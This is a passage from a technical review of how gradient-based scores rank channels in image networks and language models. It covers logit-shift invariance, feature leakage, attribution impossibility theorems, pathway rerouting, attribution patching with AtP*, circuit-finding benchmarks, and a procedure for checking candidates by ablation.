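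$$\tilde p_c=\frac{e^{y_c+g}}{\sum_m e^{y_m+g}}=\frac{e^{g}\,e^{y_c}}{e^{g}\sum_m e^{y_m}}=p_c.$$

Every probability is the same as before, and so is the training loss. The gradient of each logit, however, becomes

$$\frac{\partial\tilde y_c}{\partial a_k(i,j)}=\frac{\partial y_c}{\partial a_k(i,j)}+\frac{\partial g}{\partial a_k(i,j)}.$$

Since $g$ can be any differentiable function, the second term can have any size and sign. In the difference between two logits, $g$ cancels before anyone takes a gradient:

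$$\tilde y_c-\tilde y_m=(y_c+g)-(y_m+g)=y_c-y_m.$$

For example, let the "cat" logit be $3a_1+a_2$ and the "dog" logit be $a_1+2a_2$. The gradient of "cat" is 3 for channel 1 and 1 for channel 2, so channel 1 ranks first. Adding $5a_2$ to both logits changes these gradients to 3 and 6, so channel 2 ranks first. The gradients of "cat" minus "dog" are 2 and −1 both before and after the addition.

Further training wouldn't undo the change. Lerma and Lucas, who made such a change to VGG19, point out that the derivative of the loss with respect to the added function is zero. Training therefore adjusts the other weights exactly as it would have without the addition.

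Removing channels and recording the drop in one logit, as Dhamdhere and colleagues did in GoogLeNet, has the same problem as using gradients. If both activations in the example are 1, setting channel 2 to zero lowers the "cat" logit by 1 in the original network and by 6 in the altered one. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry avoided this problem by measuring the margin, which is a difference between logits. For tests that remove pixels, Srinivas and Fleuret recommend recording the change in probability or accuracy instead of the logit, which makes equal sense for channels.

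It is less clear how much this matters in ordinary networks, which nobody has tampered with. If logit gradients could be arbitrary, why do they usually look sensible? Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that the logits also carry information about how typical an image is. If all classes are equally common, one can read a logit as

$$y_c(x)=\log p(x\mid c)+\text{constant},$$

where $p(x\mid c)$ is the probability density that the network implicitly assigns to image $x$ within class $c$. Adding $g$ changes these densities but not the choice between classes. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with an extra loss term that brought the implicit densities closer to the real distribution of images. The gradients became more structured and explained more. Making the match worse had the opposite effect.

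If they are right, a channel that responds to natural photographs in general could have a large gradient for every logit without helping the network choose between classes. Ranking by a difference between logits would remove the part of the channel's score that all classes share.

### Features that aren't in the image

A gradient can also highlight places where the image contains nothing relevant. In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (2021), Shah, Jain and Netrapalli built images from two blocks, one with the digit that determined the label and one with an uninformative pattern. The digit could be in either position. The gradients of ordinarily trained networks highlighted both blocks. Shah et al. call this feature leakage, because features from other images in the dataset show up in the map for this one. Networks trained to withstand small adversarial changes showed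 much less of it.

A linear model shows how leakage can arise. If the digit may appear in either half of the image, the model can apply the same weights $w$ to both halves and add the results:

$$y=w\cdot x_{\text{top}}+w\cdot x_{\text{bottom}}.$$

The gradient is $w$ in both halves, wherever the digit is. It correctly measures sensitivity, since adding part of a digit to the empty half would change the output, but it does not show what the network detected.

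Plain gradients picked out the relevant half of Yona and Greenfeld's paired photographs, which seems to be evidence against leakage. But the network had to tell two groups of real objects apart in those pairs, and a few example maps can't show how often leakage occurs.

This criticism applies fully to channels. A channel with a large gradient and no activation, like channel B in the four-channel example, represents a feature that the network could have used but did not detect in this image. Multiplying the gradient by the activation reduces the channel's score to zero. For pixels, the same remedy works only if the empty part of the image is encoded as zero.

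### What complete and linear scores can't reveal

Choosing a score for its mathematical properties won't necessarily fix these failures. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2024) proves that two popular properties don't guarantee useful answers and can even prevent them. The proofs rely on assumptions about both the scores and the networks.

The first premise is completeness, with the change in output measured from a single baseline or from the average over a set of baselines. The second is linearity, which Wang and colleagues define as follows. If a model is a weighted sum of two others, its scores must be the same weighted sum of their scores:

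$$f=\alpha f_1+\beta f_2\quad\Rightarrow\quad C_k(f)=\alpha\,C_k(f_1)+\beta\,C_k(f_2).$$

The third premise is that the class of possible models is rich enough, which roughly means that it includes models that behave differently close to the input but agree further away, as ReLU networks can. Under these premises, someone who knows only the scores may do no better than random guessing at predicting how the model responds to changes near the input.

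A single channel shows why. Let its activation be 1 and its baseline 0, and compare two possible later networks:

$$f(a)=a,\qquad h(a)=3a-8\max(0,\,a-0.75).$$

Both networks output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the actual activation, so any score that satisfies completeness is 1 for both and can't distinguish them. But a slight increase in the activation raises the output of $f$ and lowers that of $h$, whose slope at 1 is −5. If the output is a sum of such functions, one per channel, the same argument applies to each channel separately, provided that the score is linear and gives zero to any channel a function doesn't use.

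The channel scores discussed so far meet the two conditions on scores to different degrees:

| Score | Complete | Linear |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient magnitude | No | No |
| Mean gradient (Grad-CAM's weight) | No | Yes |
| Gradient times activation | Only in special cases, such as linear later layers | Yes |
| Integrated Gradients over a layer's activations | Yes | Yes |
| Conductance | Yes, if the whole signal passes through the layer | Yes |
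| Shapley values | Yes | Yes |
| Ablation effect of single channels | No | Yes |

The theorems therefore cover Integrated Gradients, Shapley values and usually conductance. They don't cover the gradient-magnitude score, but that isn't a reason to prefer it. The gradient distinguishes $f$ from $h$ because it is the slope at the current activation, and the question is about that slope. It wouldn't help with a question about removing the channel, since both networks lose 1 point when the activation goes to zero.

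The theorems' condition on the networks isn't met after the last convolutional layer of ResNet-50. Only averaging and a linear classifier remain there, so the later network is linear, unlike $h$. Dividing a channel's contribution by its average activation therefore gives its weight, which determines the effect of any change to the channel. After earlier layers, the later network is flexible enough for the theorems to be relevant, but they show only what can happen in some networks, not what usually happens in trained ones.

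Bilodeau and colleagues advise stating the question first and then answering it by running the model repeatedly on changed inputs. For questions about removing channels, this means ablating them.

### The same prediction through different channels

Running a network on changed inputs also has a weakness, because the network may reach the same answer in a different way. Zhang and McMillan call this pathway rerouting and study it in the insertion test, a standard way to judge saliency maps. The test starts from a blank image, restores the pixels in order of their scores and averages the probability of the predicted class over the steps. A high result means the highest-scoring pixels bring back the prediction quickly.

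To find out what produces a high score on this test, they optimised for it directly. Their method, Ensemble Quantile Optimization (EQO), adjusts a series of nested masks, which retain between 10% and 90% of the image, to raise the logit of the predicted class. It then averages the masks into one map. On ImageNet, EQO's insertion score was 0.729 in VGG-16 and 0.849 in ResNet-50, while the best existing methods in the comparison scored 0.487 and 0.566.

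They then checked which channels the high scores depended on. For each original image, they looked at the last block of convolutional features, which has 512 channels in VGG-16 and 2,048 in ResNet-50. They set to zero the channel whose removal lowered the class probability most, then the channel whose removal lowered it most after that, and so on until the probability had fallen to half or less. With these channels still switched off, they repeated the insertion test and computed

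$$\rho=\frac{\text{insertion score without the selected channels}}{\text{insertion score of the intact network}}.$$

A low $\rho$ means that the restored pixels act through the channels that supported the original prediction. The results for 3,000 ImageNet images include those for EQO with a correction called ClipGrad:

| Map | Insertion, VGG-16 | $\rho$, VGG-16 | Insertion, ResNet-50 | $\rho$, ResNet-50 |
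|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.210 | 0.339 | 0.257 | 0.350 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.098 | 0.357 | 0.154 | 0.335 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.453 | 0.388 | 0.563 | 0.433 |
| EQO | 0.729 | 0.793 | 0.849 | 0.822 |
| EQO with ClipGrad | 0.512 | 0.360 | 0.590 | 0.422 |

These channels were chosen so that removing them at least halved the class probability of the original images. Removing them lowered the insertion score of EQO's masked images by only about a fifth. The number of channels removed doesn't explain the other methods' drops in score, because removing the same number of random channels from VGG-16 left about 99.5% of the score.

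In a second test, Zhang and McMillan ran EQO on a completely black image, once for each of the other 999 ImageNet classes. Five convolutional networks gave the masked image the requested label in 92.8% to 100% of the trials. ClipGrad reduced this to at most 0.1%. It filters the gradients at each layer during optimisation to block any update that would move an activation further from its value on the original image.

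The ratio $\rho$ alone doesn't prove that the network used different channels to reach its prediction. EQO maximises a logit, but the insertion test measures a probability, and the log-odds of a very confident prediction can drop a lot before its probability falls noticeably. If the log-odds drop by 3, a probability of 0.5 falls to 0.05, while one of 0.9999 falls only to 0.998. EQO's images might therefore use the same channels as the originals, but with a larger margin. The black images are better evidence of a different computation, since they can't reproduce the original one. The activations also moved away from those of the original images. In the last block of VGG-16, their cosine similarity to the originals was 0.344 for EQO and 0.688 with ClipGrad. But it was only 0.260 for Integrated Gradients, so low similarity alone isn't a sign that the network used different channels.

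Zhang and McMillan acknowledge that $\rho$ depends on how they choose and remove channels. Replacing channels with their means instead of with zeros sometimes gave ratios above 1, which are hard to interpret. But in VGG-16, EQO had by far the highest ratio for all nine combinations of three layers and three stopping points.

Rerouting can also affect experiments on channels. If a network still recognises a class with only its highest-ranked channels left, those channels may be doing something they didn't do before, like the units that switched on in the pruning experiment by Khakzar and colleagues. The final accuracy would not reveal such a change, but comparing the remaining channels' activations with their original values would.

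The low $\rho$ for plain gradients is weak evidence in favor of saliency maps, because it suggests that the highlighted pixels act through the usual channels. It doesn't show that ranking the channels themselves by gradient would find those channels. Zhang and McMillan selected them by repeated removal and don't report how many would rank near the top by gradient.

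## Using gradient scores to choose which channels to test

Zhang and McMillan found important channels by repeated removal, which is practical in the last block of a network but slow in a whole network. The ResNet-50 that Shah, Ilyas and Mądry studied has 22,720 filters, so removing each one separately takes 22,720 forward passes per image. Gradient scores for all the filters can be computed with one forward and one backward pass. If a backward pass takes about twice as long as a forward pass, this takes as long as three forward passes, or roughly 1/7,600 of the time needed to remove every filter separately.

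Gradient scores take so little compute that even a flawed score can be useful for choosing candidates, as long as each candidate is then tested by removing it. Scoring every channel and removing the top 200 one at a time would take as long as 203 forward passes, less than 1% of the full search. If a channel's score is too high, removing the channel reveals the mistake and wastes one forward pass. A score that is too low is a more serious error, because the channel never gets tested.

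### Attribution patching

In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda recommends this use of gradients for language models. In activation patching, an existing technique, researchers run a model on two inputs that differ in one detail, copy one component's activation from one run into the other, and measure how the output changes. In Nanda's main example, each input is a sentence that stops just before the name of the person who receives a bag. Swapping the giver's name changes the correct answer, and the output measured is the difference between the two names' logits.

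Activation patching needs a forward pass for every component. Attribution patching estimates all the results from two forward passes and one backward pass. For channels, with images $x$ and $x'$, the estimated change in the output when channel $k$ takes its activations from $x'$ is

$$P_k=\sum_{i,j}\big(a_k(i,j;x')-a_k(i,j;x)\big)\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_k(i,j)}\bigg|_{x}.$$

Replacing the activations from $x'$ with zeros turns $P_k$ into gradient times activation with the opposite sign. Rescaling or shifting a channel doesn't affect $P_k$, because the formula uses the difference between two activations.

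Nanda compared the estimates with real patching in GPT-2 Small, a language model. They were accurate for attention heads (components that move information between words) and most layer outputs, but poor for the running sum that all the layers add to and for the first of the layers that process each word separately. The estimates are linear approximations, which work best for small changes, and patching the running sum replaces most of the signal at once. A single channel is usually a small part of its layer, which should help, but results from one language model can't show how accurate the estimates would be for channels.

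The direction of the patch also matters. Nanda mostly copies activations from the input with the behaviour of interest into the other input, which tests whether a component is enough to restore the behaviour. Suppose one image activates the redundant channels E and F, whose term in the logit is $5\min(E+F,1)$, and another image activates neither. Setting E to 0 on the first image doesn't change the logit, and the gradient there is zero. But copying E's activation of 1 into the second image raises the logit by 5, and the gradient at the second image predicts this exactly. If the term is instead $5\max(E+F-1,0)$, so that the network needs both channels, only setting E to 0 on the first image has an effect. Scoring in both directions finds candidates in both cases and takes only one more backward pass.

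### Looking for what the gradient missed

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, studied how attribution patching misses important components. They ranked components by the absolute value of their estimated effects, then actually patched them, starting from the top. In tests on language models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, this found the most influential components with less computation than any alternative they tried, including patching components in blocks or random subsets. They identified two causes of missed components and corrected for them in a version called AtP\*.

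The first cause is saturation, which in language models often occurs in the softmax that sets how much one word draws on another. AtP\* recomputes this softmax exactly and uses the gradient only for the steps after it. The same method would work for channels whose effect levels off in the next step. For the saturated channel C in the four-channel example, that step is $\min(\sum_i C_i,1)$. Recomputing it with C at zero gives a drop of 1, and multiplying this drop by the later gradient of 3 gives the correct effect of 3. This would still miss saturation further along the network.

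The second cause is cancellation between paths. In a network with residual connections, a component affects the output directly and also through later layers. Suppose the direct effect is 10 and the indirect effect is −9, for a total of 1. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 11%, the estimated total is only 0.01. AtP\* therefore repeats the backward pass once for each of the $L$ layers, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and combines the estimates $\hat I_k^{(\ell)}$:

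$$\hat c_k=\frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\big|\hat I_k^{(\ell)}\big|.$$

ResNet-50 has 16 residual blocks, so this would take 16 backward passes. If the whole indirect effect runs through one block, blocking the gradient through that block gives an estimate of 10. Blocking it through the component's own block gives 0, and the other 14 estimates stay at 0.01. The combined score is about 0.68, high enough for someone to test the component. Kramár and colleagues found that this correction helped less when they averaged over many inputs, because the cancellation tends to depend on the input.

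Neither correction guarantees that nothing important is missing, so a further check covers the low-ranked components. It sets aside the top $K$ components (1,024 in one experiment) and patches random subsets of the rest. For each remaining component, it compares the average effect of the subsets that include it with the average effect of those that don't. A statistical test then gives an upper limit, at a chosen confidence level, on the effect of any component outside the top $K$. The check assumes that component effects roughly add up. Redundant pairs violate this assumption, although some random subsets will contain both members of a pair and reveal part of their effect.

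Kramár and colleagues evaluated the rankings rather than the sizes of the estimated effects, and they didn't measure how often a score was too high. Their results therefore support using the scores to choose candidates, but not reporting the scores as measured effects.

### Gradient scores in recent benchmarks

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark of 2025 tests how well methods find circuits, the parts of a language model that carry out a given task. It keeps the parts that a method ranks highest, replaces all other activations with those from a different input, and measures how far the model's behaviour departs from the original. The score averages this departure over many circuit sizes, so lower is better.

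*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports scores for the Llama 3.1 model, averaged over five tasks, where lower is better. A random ranking scored 0.74. Ranking the connections between components by attribution patching scored 0.08. Averaging the gradients along a path of inputs scored 0.10, so the extra passes this requires didn't help on average. Ranking the components themselves was much less successful, scoring 0.45 with attribution patching and 0.41 with path-averaged gradients. These weaker results are more relevant here because a channel is a component rather than a connection.

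Arora and colleagues also tested RelP, which replaces each nonlinear step with a linear one that gives the same output for the current input. RelP also scored 0.08, and in a finer test on individual neurons it generally did better with one backward pass than Integrated Gradients did with ten. But this improvement wouldn't carry over to an ordinary ReLU network. RelP treats a nonlinear function as its input times a factor, and holds the factor fixed. For a ReLU, that factor is 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off, which is the same as its usual derivative. In a network with ReLUs, pooling and fixed batch normalisation, RelP is therefore the same as gradient times activation.

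*BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025) uses gradient scores as the starting point for a slower, more precise search that prunes connections. *CircuitKIT* (2026) is a software library that offers thirteen methods of finding circuits through one interface, with six diagnostics and matched baselines for checking the results. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) uses activation patching itself to find circuits in vision transformers, which are image models built like language models. It first simplifies the network's graph of connections to keep the search manageable.

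### Extracting circuits from convolutional networks

The most detailed evidence for convolutional networks concerns connections too. Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022), in *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, wanted to find the smallest part of a network that still computes the activations of one chosen filter. They removed kernels, the two-dimensional slices of a filter that each connect one input channel to one output channel. If $u$ is the map a kernel produces before the filter adds its maps together, and $f$ is the sum of the target filter's absolute activations, the kernel's score is

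$$S=\frac1N\sum_{i,j}\left|u(i,j)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial u(i,j)}\right|.$$

This is gradient times activation with the absolute value taken at each position, so positions can't cancel.

They tested the score on AlexNet, VGG11, Inception, ResNet-18 and a second AlexNet trained to have many weights near zero. In each network, they chose 60 filters from the third through last convolutional layers and scored the kernels on 2,000 ImageNet images. They then pruned the kernels that feed each filter, keeping between 99% and 0.1% of them, and correlated the filter's activations before and after pruning, without retraining the network.

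Pruning by gradient times activation preserved the activations better than pruning by weight size. Gradient times weight did about as well, and rescoring the kernels as pruning proceeded brought no clear further benefit here. In the AlexNet with many small weights, the activations of all 896 filters in the last three convolutional layers kept a correlation above 0.99 with the originals after half of the kernels were removed. With fewer kernels left, the results varied widely between filters. One filter in the third layer of AlexNet kept highly correlated activations with 13 of its 12,864 kernels.

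These experiments remove thousands of kernels together, which is a harder test than removing them one at a time. However, Hamblin and colleagues measured the absolute value of the correlation, which would be perfect even if pruning had shrunk every activation to a tenth of its size. They also used the same 2,000 images to score the kernels and test the circuits. Even if a small circuit can do the job alone, another set of kernels might also be enough.

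*Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits* (Rajaram, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) starts from a few example images of a concept and traces which neurons depend on which across layers. It reports that the circuits found this way causally affect the model's output. In a poster on the project, Rajaram describes the score as a combination of activation and gradient, and says a circuit can be tested by corrupting all connections between its first two layers or by removing all its neurons. Removing a circuit from CLIP, a model that matches images with text, protected the model from attacks that use misleading text. *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks* (Andrade, Alvarez and Konkle, 2025) extends the approach of Hamblin and colleagues from single filters to whole output categories.

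### A checking procedure

The four-channel example, extended with the redundant pair E and F, shows how to combine gradient scores with removals. Adding the pair raises the logit from 7 to 12. Removing a channel means setting it to zero.

| Channel | Gradient times activation | Integrated Gradients from zero | Drop in logit when removed alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
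| C | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 0 | 2.5 | 0 |
| F | 0 | 2.5 | 0 |

1. **Score the channels by gradient times activation.** This selects A and leaves out the inactive channel B, but it misses the saturated channels C, E and F.
2. **Add a path-integrated score.** Integrated Gradients adds C, E and F to the candidates. Its scores add up to 12, so the program has followed the path in small enough steps.
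3. **Remove each candidate alone.** This confirms A and C and would expose any channel whose score was too high. E and F seem to do nothing, but the gap between their scores and their effects is a reason to keep testing them.
4. **Remove a random sample of the low-ranked channels.** Only B and D are left here, and removing either one changes nothing. In a larger network, this step estimates how many important channels both scores have missed.
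5. **Remove some groups.** Removing E and F together lowers the logit by 5, which reveals the redundancy. Removing A and C together lowers it by 7, the sum of their separate effects.
6. **Report the agreement.** The correlation with the effects of single removals is 0.76 for gradient times activation and 0.73 for Integrated Gradients. It is −0.38 for the gradient-magnitude score.

Gradient times activation had higher correlations than Integrated Gradients, but it found only one of the four influential channels, while Integrated Gradients found all four. Besides the correlations, a report should therefore give the number of influential channels each score found, including those that matter only as part of a group.

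For the 22,720 filters of ResNet-50, conductance is the more practical path-integrated score because one series of images covers every layer. Computing it with 50 steps takes about as long as 150 forward passes. Removing 200 candidates, 300 random low-ranked filters and 200 groups takes another 700 passes. The first gradient score adds about 3, for a total of about 853 forward passes per image, less than 4% of what removing every filter one at a time would take.

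The random sample puts only a loose bound on how many influential filters the scores could have missed. If none of the 300 sampled filters has an effect above some threshold, we can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of the low-ranked filters do, which could still be 225 filters. The random-subset test from AtP\* could tighten this bound if the filters' effects roughly add up.

Redundancy is harder to rule out, because the procedure tests only 200 of the many possible groups. Choosing groups from channels that score high but have little effect alone makes redundancy more likely to be found, as it did for E and F. This doesn't help find a backup channel that is inactive until another channel is removed, since such a channel can score zero on every measure in the table. Rescoring the network after removing the strongest candidates can reveal some of these backup channels.
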